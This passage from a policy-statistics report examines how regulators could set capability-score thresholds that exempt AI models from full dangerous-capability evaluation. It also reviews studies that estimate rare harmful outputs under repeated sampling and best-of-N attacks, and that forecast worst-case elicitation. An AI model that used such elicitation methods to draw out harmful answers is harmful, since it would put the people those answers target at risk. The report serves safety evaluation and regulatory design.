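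That 9 percent is an average over all the samples a regulator might have drawn. If the ten tested models happened to score unusually high, the true miss rate is higher. A tolerance bound limits this risk because, with a stated confidence, at most a stated share of the population lies beyond it. Using the lowest score among k tested hazardous models as the threshold misses more than 5 percent of all hazardous models only if all k score above the point that 5 percent of hazardous models fall below. The probability of this is 0.95^k, which drops below 5 percent at k = 59. This is the same number as for clean attempts by one model, because the equation is the same.

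| Hazardous models tested | Average chance of missing the next one | Confidence that the line catches at least 95% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 10% |
| 10 | 9% | 40% |
| 19 | 5% | 62% |
| 59 | 1.7% | 95% |

The statistician Samuel Wilks published the method in 1941. According to *Sampling strategy and statistical analysis for radioactive waste characterization* (2019), Germany's nuclear safety institute introduced it to nuclear engineering in the early 1990s. It suits engineers who can run a computer simulation 59 times, but a regulator can't commission 59 hazardous AI models to test.

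Even with 59 results, the threshold can vary from one sample to another. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) took the highest result of 59 simulated runs as a safety limit, then repeated this 1,000 times. In 234 cases the new limit was higher than the original. The method also wastes data because, according to *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026), it has to use one of the observed values as the limit. For example, a regulator with 92 hazardous models would still have to use the lowest score, although this gives 99 percent confidence and only 95 is required. Using the second-lowest score would take at least 93 models.

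### A bell curve for the hazardous models

A regulator with only ten hazardous models can get a 95 percent tolerance bound by assuming that their scores follow a bell curve. The bound is the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. If the true mean and standard deviation were known, the multiple would be 1.645, which cuts off the lowest 5 percent of the curve. Since both are estimated from ten scores, the multiple rises to 2.911.

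```
mean and spread known exactly:   150 − 1.645 × 5.01  =  141.8
both estimated from ten models:  150 − 2.911 × 5.01  =  135.4
```

The 6.4-point difference comes from having so few models. For the same mean and standard deviation, the threshold would be about 129 with five hazardous models, 138 with twenty and 140 with a hundred.

Such bounds are standard in other fields. *Normal Tolerance Interval Procedures in the tolerance Package* cites their use in documents from the US Environmental Protection Agency, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the standards body ISO. Their weakness here is that the threshold lies below every hazardous model observed, so its position depends on the assumed shape of the curve where there are no data.

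### Regression on all forty models

Both methods so far ignore the 30 non-hazardous models. They limit the share of hazardous models that fall below the line, but a regulator also needs to know how likely a model with a particular score is to be hazardous. Logistic regression estimates this by fitting an S-shaped curve to all forty results:

```
chance of hazard at score x  =  1 / (1 + exp(−0.308 × (x − 145.9)))
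```

The fitted chance that a model scoring 142 is hazardous is 23 percent, while the 9 percent miss rate is the share of hazardous models that a line at 142 would exempt. Suppose developers release 100 more models in the same proportions, 25 of them hazardous. The line would miss two or three of the 25 and exempt about 62 non-hazardous models, so only about 3.5 percent of all exempt models would be hazardous. But most exempt models score far below the line, and the danger is concentrated in those just under it. A regulator deciding where to set the line therefore needs the 23 percent figure, which is far too high for an exemption.

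The fitted curve is at 5 percent at a score of 136. With only ten hazardous models, though, many other curves fit almost as well, and a confidence band shows how far they spread. A cautious regulator would set the threshold at the highest score where the upper edge of the band is no more than 5 percent. That score is about 125 for a one-sided 95 percent band calculated with a likelihood-ratio method, which compares how well different curves explain the data.

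The Wald method, a common shortcut, gives a value of about 115. The two methods agree closely on large data sets, so a gap of ten points suggests that this data set is too small for the shortcut. A rule that requires only "95 percent confidence" therefore lets developers choose whichever method gives them the more convenient threshold.

### A cautious prior

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a statement of what the analyst believed before seeing the data, and updates it. A regulator might suspect that hazardous models can score lower than the ten tested ones, because evaluators have mostly tested large, expensive models. One way to express this is to add imaginary hazardous models to the real ones. Suppose the regulator adds five, with a mean of 135 and a standard deviation of 10, and keeps the bell-curve assumption:

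```
combined mean        (10 × 150 + 5 × 135) / 15               =  145
squared deviations   226 + 400 + (10 × 5 / 15) × (150 − 135)²  =  1,376
standard deviation   √(1,376 / 14)                           =  9.9
threshold            145 − 2.566 × 9.9                       =  119.6
```

The real models contribute 226 to the total, the imaginary ones contribute 400, and the distance between the two groups' means accounts for the rest. The multiple is 2.566 because there are now 15 models.

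The result depends heavily on the prior. With two imaginary models instead of five, the threshold would be 125.7. A developer who believed that hazardous models score higher might add five imaginary models with a mean of 155 and a standard deviation of 5, which would give a threshold of 137.8. The same ten results can therefore produce thresholds 18 points apart. More data would reduce the prior's influence. With 40 real hazardous models of the same mean and spread, the cautious regulator's threshold would rise to about 133.

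This sensitivity is a reason to publish the prior and commit to it before anyone sees the results. It is a weaker reason to avoid the method, because a Bayesian would also get the bell-curve bound of 135.4 from a standard prior that adds no imaginary models. A regulator who uses that bound in effect gives no weight to suspicions about untested models.

### Choosing among the lines

| Method | Exemption threshold | Non-hazardous models it would exempt, out of 30 |
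|---|---|---|
| Lowest hazardous score | 142 | 25 |
| Bell-curve tolerance bound | 135.4 | 22 |
| Regression, upper edge of the band at 5% | 125 | 17 |
| Bell curve with a cautious prior | 119.6 | 14 |

The highest and lowest thresholds are 22 points apart, slightly more than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index. Using the lowest threshold instead of the highest would require full evaluations of 11 more models that turn out not to be hazardous.

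The regression band seems the best basis for an exemption, since it limits the risk for a model at the threshold and uses all the data. The lowest score among hazardous models is hard to defend as a threshold when only ten models have been tested. The Bayesian threshold is useful as a check. If a modestly suspicious prior moves it a long way, the data are too weak to settle where the threshold belongs.

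The figures of 5 percent and 95 percent again depend on how much risk is tolerable, which companies rarely state. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded twelve companies' policies, and every company scored below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi et al., 2025) asked 166 experts what thresholds should look like. Most agreed that thresholds should be justified and account for uncertainty, but there was no consensus on how to justify a particular one.

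### Related models

The calculations treat the ten hazardous models as independent evidence. In practice, several would come from the same developer and share training data, methods and perhaps a teacher model. If one of these related models becomes hazardous at an unusually low score, the others probably do too.

Suppose the ten models come from four families, with an average of 2.5 models per family and a correlation of 0.6 within families. The correction used for repeated tasks gives an approximate design effect of 1 + 1.5 × 0.6 = 1.9, so the ten models provide about as much information as five independent ones. The bell-curve threshold then drops from 135.4 to about 129.

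For the lowest-score method, the regulator can count families instead of models. If the families are exchangeable, the chance that a fifth family contains a hazardous model scoring below 142 is 1 in 5. Reducing that chance to 5 percent would take 19 families with hazardous members, and a 95 percent tolerance bound would take 59. Few companies train leading models from scratch, so there may not be 59 such families for as long as exemption thresholds matter.

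### Future models and wrong results

Exchangeability is doubtful for AI models, even across families, because training methods change. A developer that learns to train a small model intensively in one skill can produce a hazardous model with a lower general score than any earlier hazardous model. A threshold of 142 also gives developers a reason to aim for 141, so models will cluster just below it, where the regression found the highest risk among exempt models.

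Some of the results behind the line will also be wrong. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model an evaluation as a set of tests ordered by the level of danger they can detect. The estimate is the highest level that any test reveals, so it can be too low but never too high. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance of missing that a model has crossed a hazard threshold is

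```
exp(−sensitivity × distance past the threshold)
```

With a sensitivity of 0.1 per unit of danger, testers would miss 61 percent of models that are 5 units past the danger threshold but only 14 percent of those 20 units past it. This calculation assumes that tests never exaggerate, which is questionable because a written test can overstate practical skill. Still, it shows a bias that more tests of strong models won't remove. Most of the hazardous models that testers miss are just past the danger threshold. These also tend to have the lowest general scores of the hazardous models, and the exemption threshold depends on exactly those models.

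One wrong result can change the threshold substantially. If the model that scored 128 was hazardous and better elicitation would have shown it, the lowest hazardous score drops from 142 to 128. The bell-curve threshold falls from 135.4 to 125, partly because the extra model increases the estimated spread.

After an exemption threshold takes effect, such mistakes become harder to find, because nobody fully evaluates the models below it. A regulator could keep collecting evidence by evaluating a random sample of exempt models. If it sampled 59 models and found none hazardous, it could be 95 percent confident that no more than 5 percent of exempt models are hazardous. This check doesn't require known hazardous models or assume a bell curve, but it does depend on evaluations that would detect a hazard. Running 59 human trials would be prohibitively expensive, so the check is realistic only with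 automated evaluations.

### The July 2026 proposal for a cyber floor

Real data are much scarcer than the data in the invented example. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed a common minimum standard for cyber ability, which they call a floor, based on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. A model would need stronger safeguards once its rate of complete attacks was distinguishable from zero. Testers would fix the number of attempts and the software around the model in advance, and limit each attempt to 100 million tokens.

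The paper defends zero as the dividing line on the grounds that no model before 2026 had completed the attack and that a figure such as 5 percent would be easier to dispute. A shared rule would also have treated GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview alike in April 2026. OpenAI added safeguards to GPT-5.5 under its own cyber threshold, while Anthropic had no cyber threshold, even though Mythos Preview completed the attack more often.

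The floor requires the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson interval to be above zero, so that the decision doesn't depend on one lucky attempt. This doesn't work, because the lower end is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once. For one success in ten, it is about 0.3 percent with the two-sided interval the paper uses. Requiring two successes, or a lower bound above 1 percent, would protect against a fluke. But since one genuine success shows that a model can carry out the attack, the floor may not need a confidence bound.

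The paper lists results for six models. The one-sided 95 percent bounds below are for the five that had the full token budget.

| Model | Complete attacks | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 of 15 | 0% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 26% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0 of 10 | 0% | 26% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 4% | 51% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | 30% | 85% |

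Anterola and colleagues put the success rate of the first three models below 5 percent, but 10 or 15 failures are too few to support that figure, as the upper bounds show. The sixth model, GPT-4o, failed ten times with only a tenth of the token budget, so its result is even weaker evidence of what it could do with the full budget. Success in this test rises steadily with the budget, with no sign of leveling off.

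The paper also gives scores on Anthropic's capability index for three of the models: about 145 for Opus 4.5, 152 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview. If completing the attack counts as hazardous, these scores are a real data set that this method can use, with one hazardous model. The lowest hazardous score is 161, and the next hazardous model has a 50 percent chance of scoring lower. A bell curve can't be fitted to a single score, which has no spread. Ordinary logistic regression fails too, because when every hazardous model outscores every non-hazardous one, a steeper curve always fits better. A Bayesian analysis would produce a threshold, but the prior would determine it almost entirely. GPT-5.5 can't be added to the data set, because Anthropic calculates its index from its own selection of benchmarks and the scores aren't comparable with public ones.

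For biology, the paper concludes that no floor is possible yet. No single existing test covers every step of an attack, is still hard enough to separate the best models, and has been checked by several organizations. An exemption threshold for biology would face the same obstacle, because there would be no trusted hazard result to compare general scores with.

### Upper bounds, lower bounds and the burden of proof

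A lower bound suits the floor, which is meant to establish that a model has a dangerous ability. An exemption needs an upper bound to support the claim that the ability is absent. When the evidence is unclear, a model escapes the duty under a lower-bound rule, which requires proof of the hazard, but gets no exemption under an upper-bound rule, which requires proof that the hazard is low.

Environmental regulators use both the lower and upper confidence limits. Groundwater guidance from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) recommends the lower limit for deciding whether pollution has risen above a standard, and the upper limit for deciding whether a clean-up has brought it back below. A site is therefore presumed clean until the data show it is polluted, and then presumed polluted until the data show it is clean. A National Academies report applies the upper limit to contaminated equipment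 and areas, and notes that this limit can be over the standard even when every measurement is under it.

With small samples, the choice of bound can decide nearly every case. Suppose a regulator considers a success rate of 25 percent hazardous and allows ten attempts. A model must succeed at least six times to prove that its rate exceeds 25 percent, and no result can prove that its rate is below 25 percent, since even ten failures give an upper bound of 26 percent. A lower-bound rule would therefore exempt every model with five or fewer successes, while an upper-bound rule would exempt none of them.

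The rules also give developers opposite incentives. A developer benefits from a short, inconclusive test if the regulator has to prove a hazard, but from a longer test if the developer has to prove that the hazard is low, provided the model is weak. The second incentive is far more useful because the developer controls the model and usually pays for the testing.

A regulator can use both bounds on the chance of hazard. A model whose lower bound is above the limit would require safeguards, a model whose upper bound is below the limit would be exempt, and any other model would go to full evaluation. A low threshold on general scores is the cautious choice because it keeps the upper bound small for every model below the threshold.

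### A mature example from toxicology

Food safety regulators have faced a similar problem for decades, because food contains traces of thousands of substances that nobody has tested thoroughly. The threshold of toxicological concern is a daily intake below which a substance of unknown toxicity is unlikely to cause harm. *Guidance on the use of the Threshold of Toxicological Concern approach* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2019) sets out how the European Food Safety Authority applies it.

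The main limits come from a database of 613 chemicals with 2,941 results, mostly from animal studies. Each result is the highest dose at which a study saw no harm. For each chemical, the database's creators took the lowest such dose across species, sexes and types of harm, and divided it by three if the study was too short to show long-term effects. They sorted the chemicals into three classes by structure and found the fifth percentile in each class, the dose that only 5 percent of its chemicals fall below. Then they divided by 100, the usual factor for applying animal results to people. For Class III, the calculation is

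```
fifth percentile           150 µg per kg of body weight per day
divided by 100             1.5 µg per kg per day
for a person of 60 kg      90 µg per day
```

| Group | Chemicals in the main database | Limit, µg per kg per day | Limit for a 60 kg person, µg per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class I: simple structures that the body breaks down easily | 137 | 30 | 1,800 |
| Class II: intermediate | 28 | 9 | 540 |
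| Class III: structures that suggest possible toxicity | 448 | 1.5 | 90 |
| Organophosphates and carbamates | Separate analysis | 0.3 | 18 |
| Substances that may damage DNA or cause cancer that way | Separate cancer data | 0.0025 | 0.15 |

The lowest limit has a different basis. *Advances and Refinements in the Development and Application* (Patlewicz, Worth and colleagues, 2022) reports that limits derived from cancer data correspond to an extra lifetime risk of one in a million. Regulators therefore agreed on a tolerable risk first and calculated the intake from it.

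The approach excludes substances that the database doesn't represent, such as metals, proteins, nanomaterials and organosilicon compounds. It also excludes some with special properties, including steroids, substances that build up in the body and certain very potent carcinogens. An excluded substance can return to the scheme if evidence supports its return. For example, More and colleagues readmitted hydrazines because only 2 of the 57 with data exceeded the one-in-a-million risk at the lowest limit.

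Even this scheme has trouble with small samples, because Class II is based on 28 chemicals. Using the lowest dose among them as the limit would give only 76 percent confidence of covering 95 percent of the class, and the fifth percentile is less cautious than that. In 2012 the Authority's scientists recommended treating Class II substances as Class III, which would have cut their limit to a sixth of its value. A later expert workshop favored keeping the class, and the 2019 guidance kept it. The 2012 advice is the better model for AI because a group with too few tested members should get the limit of the next stricter group.

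Estimates from larger classes also vary somewhat. *Threshold of Toxicological Concern*, a 2021 study of chemicals that cause cancer without damaging DNA, repeatedly removed a random 5 percent of its substances. For 90 Class III chemicals, the fifth percentile varied threefold. A safety factor of 100 can cover an error of that size. Analyses of several other data sets have broadly confirmed the original limits. *AI redefine untargeted metabolomics* reports that an international workshop reaffirmed them in 2025 and discussed versions that would state a range of uncertainty instead of a fixed cutoff.

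AI has a partial equivalent of the excluded classes, in rules such as METR's that deny exemptions to models with special biological training. But it has only a handful of tested models, nearly all among the most capable of their time, while chemistry has hundreds of tested examples from a wide range of substances. Unlike a chemical's toxicity, a model's abilities can also grow after it has been classified, through new tools or further training. And while chemists can determine a substance's class from its structure, outsiders usually have to rely on the developer to disclose what a model was trained on.

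Toxicology's safety factor doesn't carry over either. Dividing a dose by 100 gives a meaningful quantity because doses have a true zero, but a capability index has none, so a hundredth of a score of 142 is meaningless. A regulator could divide training compute by 100, but compute is a poor guide to danger. The margin on an index has to be a number of points, and regulators have no body of experience comparable to toxicology's for judging how many are enough.

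European regulators use the toxicological threshold mainly for impurities, breakdown products and flavorings. They don't use it where food law requires toxicity data, as it does for pesticides and food additives. An AI model is closer to a pesticide, in that a company makes it deliberately and sells it for its effects. Exempting models from required tests on the basis of a general score would go further than European food regulators do, even though they have a much better data set.

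## Rare outcomes and outlier models

An exemption threshold relies on what a model usually does and what models with similar scores can usually do. Exceptions to these patterns are often called "tail risk", but the term covers three separate problems. A model that nearly always fails or refuses may still produce a dangerous answer once in a million attempts. A model with a low general score may be an outlier, far more capable in one dangerous field than its score suggests. And one incident may do more damage than all earlier ones together. Evidence about one of these problems is little help in assessing the others. For example, ten million more attempts with one model would reveal its rare answers, but not whether the next developer's model is an outlier or how much harm a dangerous answer could do.

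### Rare outputs over many attempts

If a model produces a harmful output with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one harmful output in N attempts is

```
1 − (1 − p)^N

for p = 1% and N = 100:   1 − 0.99^100  =  63%
```

If 299 test attacks on a model all fail, the true success rate could still be nearly 1 percent, so the test can't rule out a 63 percent chance that an attacker who tries 100 times will succeed at least once. An output that occurs once in a million attempts on average has the same chance of appearing at least once in a million attempts.

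The formula assumes that every request has the same chance of working. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) lets the chance vary between requests, following a beta distribution. Suppose the chance averages 1 percent but most requests almost never work (a beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 9.9). An attacker who repeats one randomly chosen request 100 times then has only a 22 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Using a new randomly chosen request for each attempt brings that chance back to 63 percent.

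*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained open models on 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6 percent of the requests. Over 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74 percent of them. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6 percent but reached 64 percent, so comparing single answers would have missed a difference between the two models. These results mainly reflect willingness to answer. Repeated sampling can't bring out knowledge a model lacks, and a small model that eventually agrees to help may still give useless advice.

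Cheap models are the most likely to be exempt, and they often handle very large numbers of requests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to estimate how a model will behave at that scale. The company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's reply and has the new model write its own. In tests on about 1.3 million conversations, the estimated rates of undesired behavior were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, although some errors were about ten times larger. The method can't be expected to measure behavior rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Behavior at that rate would occur 5,000 times a day in a product that handles a billion messages a day.

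Plain sampling soon becomes impractical as the behavior being measured gets rarer. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million takes about 10 million samples. The paper also found that failures cluster. On one type of school math problem, 82 percent of one model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. Sampling failure-prone inputs more often and correcting the estimate afterwards required up to 156 times fewer samples. But the method uses observed failures to choose inputs, so it can't help with a model that never produces the harmful output in the first rounds, which is the usual situation when a developer wants an exemption.

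Angell and colleagues estimate how often a model gives rare harmful answers by making an unsafe version of it. They adjust the model's internal activity so that it refuses less, sample answers from this version, and weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the unsafe version. Suppose the unsafe version answers harmfully half the time, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to write each of those answers. The original's harmful rate is then 0.5 / 5,000, or 1 in 10,000. Importance sampling, as this technique is called, matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators often don't have.

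Two newer methods also require fewer samples. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri) blends a model with a less safe version in varying proportions, measures how often the blends comply with harmful requests, and extends the trend to the original model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) needs no second model. It repeatedly shifts effort toward partly written answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event.

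### Extrapolating to requests nobody has tested

All these methods estimate risk for requests that the tester already has. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict the most dangerous request among many that they had not tested. Their main experiment had five steps:

1. A model that doesn't refuse wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances.
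2. For each query, the researchers calculated an elicitation probability, the chance that the tested model would give the harmful information. They mostly used the probability of one specific sentence, which they could read from the model's own word probabilities without sampling.
3. They converted each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small values.
4. From a test set of 100 to 1,000 queries, they took the ten highest scores and fitted a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that scored higher.
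5. They extended the line to predict the highest score among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values of large samples follow one of three types of distribution, whatever the rest of the data looks like. Jones and colleagues assumed the Gumbel type, which gives a straight line far out in the tail.

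To illustrate the forecast, suppose a test set has 1,000 queries. Its ten highest scores run from about the 1-in-100 query to the 1-in-1,000 query. If those two queries have elicitation probabilities of 10^−6 and 10^−4, the size of the exponent shrinks by a third between them, from 6 to 4. If the scores follow a straight line, it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries.

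```
worst query in     100    measured    10^−6
worst query in   1,000    measured    10^−4
worst query in  10,000    forecast    10^−2.67  =  0.2%
worst query in 100,000    forecast    10^−1.78  =  1.7%
```

No query in the test set had even a 1-in-1,000 chance of eliciting the information, but the forecast for a large deployment is about 1 in 60.

The real forecasts reached up to three orders of magnitude beyond the test set. On average they missed the true value by a factor of about 50, while a bell curve fitted to all the scores missed by a factor of more than 200. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. If this figure and the average miss of 50 describe the same forecasts, the other 28 percent missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, which is the error that leads to a false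 exemption.

The forecast also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used the method on real user prompts marked as toxic to predict the highest chance that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They trace such errors to noise, to a tail that isn't straight, and to rare kinds of request missing from the test set. In one experiment, specially optimized attacks made up 0.32 percent of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained no such attacks, so no formula could predict their effect from it, but a deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one.

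Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until the forecast is accurate. In a game where the model must guard a password, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold and made leaks much rarer. But without a precaution to keep training from raising the risk, the forecast improved while the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11 percent to over 50 percent. An accurate forecast therefore justifies an exemption only if the risk it predicts is low.

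Angell and colleagues had more success with extrapolation. They made 7,725 rewordings of harmful requests, and risk estimates for 30 percent of these predicted the worst cases among the rest quite well. This was easier than predicting risk in a real deployment, because a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both groups. Their results also show how unstable a single estimate is. One request had about 5 chances in a trillion of getting a harmful answer from the model Phi-4, and an innocuous paraphrase raised that to 1.5 in 1,000.

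Pernice and Aranguri object that the pattern Jones and colleagues found may reflect the mix of prompts in a data set more than the model. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, accept that dependence, define the probability of a rare outcome relative to a fixed, reproducible set of prompts, and estimate it in stages. If 10 percent of prompts reach a first level of severity, 10 percent of similar prompts beyond that level reach a second, and 30 percent of those reach the target, the overall probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 in 1,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models produce extremely long answers. Such estimates would allow a fair comparison between a new model and its reference model, though they don't describe real use.

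*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that underestimates can miss real failures, while overestimates cause false alarms. Since a missed failure usually does more harm than a false alarm, a high forecast is a good reason to refuse an exemption, but a low forecast only weakly supports granting one.

### The shape of the tail decides how common outliers are

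The estimated share of rare, outlier models depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution. A bell curve puts about 3 in 100,000 models more than four standard deviations above the average. A Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation, which has a similar shape but heavier tails, puts about 3 in 1,000 there, or about 100 times as many.

The weak model in the earlier factor-model example illustrates how this affects an exemption. Its general score was one standard deviation below average, and a model became hazardous when its dangerous skill reached one standard deviation above average.

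| Correlation between general score and hazardous skill | Distance from prediction to hazard, in standard deviations of the remainder | Chance of hazard, bell curve | Chance of hazard, Student t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 49 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 144 |
| 0.9 | 4.4 | 1 in 150,000 | 1 in 415 |

With the heavier tail, raising the correlation from 0.8 to 0.9 makes a false exemption about three times less likely, rather than 200 times. A better capability index therefore helps much less if outliers are common.

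Forty models are too few to show which curve is right. In a group that size, the expected number more than two standard deviations above average is 0.9 under the bell curve and 0.8 under the Student t. The curves differ clearly only where there are no models to count. Zhou (2026) calculated in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* that detecting a modest difference in tail shape between two models' toxicity scores takes at least 1,570 observations in the tail of each, or about 31,400 prompts per model. A pilot with 2,000 prompts suggested a large difference, which almost vanished with 30,000. Zhou also found an apparently heavy tail that was an artifact of a scoring scale with a maximum of 1. Zhou could check these results by generating more text, but a regulator has no comparable way to get the 1,570 outlier models that a similar test would need.

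Outlier models also tend to have a specific cause, such as unusual training data, rather than just being extreme cases of ordinary variation. Suppose 1 percent of developers train their models specially for a dangerous field, and half of those models become hazardous whatever their general score. Then at least 1 in 200 models below any exemption threshold is hazardous, however low the threshold is.

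### Small and specialized models

In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) argues that rules based on computing power overlook models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Using data on more than 5,000 open models, Puri found that the model size needed to average 35 percent on six general benchmarks fell about tenfold in a year. Puri also simulated the computing needs of disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns, modeled on real cases. Nearly all would run on consumer-grade hardware, and any of them could run on ten older data-center chips, which sell second-hand for thousands of dollars in total.

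The simulations estimate what a campaign would cost to run, but not whether it would succeed. Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that models of this size are good enough, but cites studies that suggest some are. In one, language models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. In another, people recognized synthetic speech only about 60 percent of the time, even though some of it came from models with fewer than 10 million parameters. These studies are good evidence that small models can do harm through fraud and disinformation, but weaker evidence that they can cause the mass-casualty harms that most hazard thresholds address.

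Any exemption based on general ability also has a gap for voice-cloning models. They can't answer questions about math or law, so they have no meaningful score on a capability index. A rule that treats a missing score as a low one would exempt them without any evidence.

Models trained on genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text raise the same problem with higher stakes. Researchers use them to predict how molecules will behave or to design new ones. Such a model could be useless as a chatbot and still have skills that few general models have, and some of those skills could help someone make a pathogen or toxin more dangerous.

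Lowering the compute threshold would be a clumsy way to catch small models. Puri found that ordinary uses of AI, such as protein research and transcribing calls, need more computing power than the simulated campaigns. A limit strict enough to stop the campaigns would therefore also restrict these legitimate uses.

### Excluding whole classes from the exemption

A better answer is to deny the exemption to any class of model for which the general score is a poor guide to danger, so that every model in the class gets a full evaluation. METR's template does this for models with special training on chemical or biological data, and toxicologists do the same for substances their database doesn't represent. The regulator defines the class by something the developer knows before testing, such as the training data or the type of output.

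Suppose 1,000 models fall below an exemption threshold. Twenty have special training, and five of those are hazardous. One of the other 980 is also hazardous.

| Rule | Extra full evaluations | Hazardous models still exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt all 1,000 | 0 | 6 |
| Lower the threshold so that only half are exempt | 500 | About 3 |
| Exclude the specialized class | 20 | 1 |

The middle row assumes that hazardous models are spread evenly across the scores below the threshold. If most scored just under the threshold, lowering it would work better. Excluding the class from the exemption is efficient here because the danger is concentrated in a small group that the regulator can recognize.

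A milder option is a separate, lower threshold for specialized models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set reporting requirements for general models trained with more than 10^26 operations and for models trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10^23. A lower threshold covers smaller specialized models without covering every student project. It still assumes that compute predicts danger among models of the same type, which needs its own evidence.

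If a rule denies the exemption to models trained "mainly" on sequence data, a developer can get around it by adding enough ordinary text to bring that share below half. Someone else may also fine-tune an exempt open-weight model on specialized data after its release. The rule should therefore count the absolute amount of specialized data and treat a fine-tuned version as a new model that needs its own decision.

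A list of excluded classes also covers only the outliers somebody has thought of. It would be safer to list the classes that can be exempt, such as general text models with ordinary training data, and to evaluate everything else until there is evidence about it. This would mean evaluating some new types of model that turn out to be harmless, but their developers are in the best position to supply the evidence.

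Definitions written for other purposes can exempt dangerous models if they are used to decide which systems need testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. That definition is sensible for directing scarce auditors to leading companies, but a law that exempted everything outside it from testing would exempt every specialized model, however dangerous.

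### Harms larger than any on record

The size of the harm also has a tail. Suppose that 999 out of 1,000 serious AI incidents cost $1 million each, and the other costs $10 billion. The true average is about $11 million. A regulator with records of only 50 incidents has a 95 percent chance of having seen none of the large ones, and would then calculate an average of $1 million, about one-eleventh of the true figure. In the remaining 5 percent of cases, the average would be at least $200 million. These errors cancel out over many repetitions, but a regulator has only one history, and will most likely get an average that is far too low.

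In a heavy-tailed distribution, rare large losses can account for much of the expected loss. Suppose that losses start at $1 million, that each tenfold increase in size makes an incident ten times rarer, and that no loss can exceed $1 trillion. Each tenfold range then contributes equally to the expected loss. Incidents above $1 billion account for half of it, although they are only 1 in 1,000. A sample of twenty incidents would have about a 2 percent chance of including one that large.

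The earlier break-even chance of 1 in 500 for a $2 million laboratory trial assumed a $1 billion loss. Under the distribution just described, losses of at least $1 billion average $6.9 billion, so a chance of about 1 in 3,500 is enough to justify the trial. If the largest possible loss were $100 billion instead of $1 trillion, the break-even chance would be about 1 in 2,300. Regulators cannot determine the largest possible loss from records of past incidents.

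The acceptable chance that an exempt model is hazardous depends on how much harm it could do. A regulator might accept a 1-in-400 chance if the hazard is a wave of phishing, but not if it is a pandemic. A single acceptable rate for all fields would be too strict for phishing or too lax for pandemics.

### Deciding where the data run out

A regulator who can't learn the shape of a tail from data can assume a heavier one, or use a bound that holds for a whole family of distributions. Under Cantelli's inequality, for example, at most 1/(1 + k²) of any distribution lies more than k standard deviations above its mean. If the distribution has a single peak, the limit is four ninths of that when k is above about 1.3. The table applies these methods to the weak model above, with a correlation of 0.9. Its last column shows how far below the hazard threshold a model's predicted skill would need to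 be for a 1-in-1,000 chance of hazard.

| Assumption about the remainder | Chance that the weak model is hazardous | Distance needed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 1 in 150,000 | 3.1 |
| Student t, three degrees of freedom | 1 in 415 | 5.9 |
| Any distribution with a single peak | At most 1 in 45 | 21 |
| Any distribution | At most 1 in 20 | 32 |

The worst-case bounds assume no particular shape for the distribution, but they are too cautious to be practical. Hardly any model would be 21 standard deviations below a hazard threshold, so a regulator who required that margin would in effect abolish the exemption. The bounds also depend on a mean and standard deviation estimated from a small number of tested models. The heavier-tailed Student t curve is a more useful check. If a model qualifies under a bell curve but not under a Student t, its exemption depends on an assumption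 that nobody can verify.

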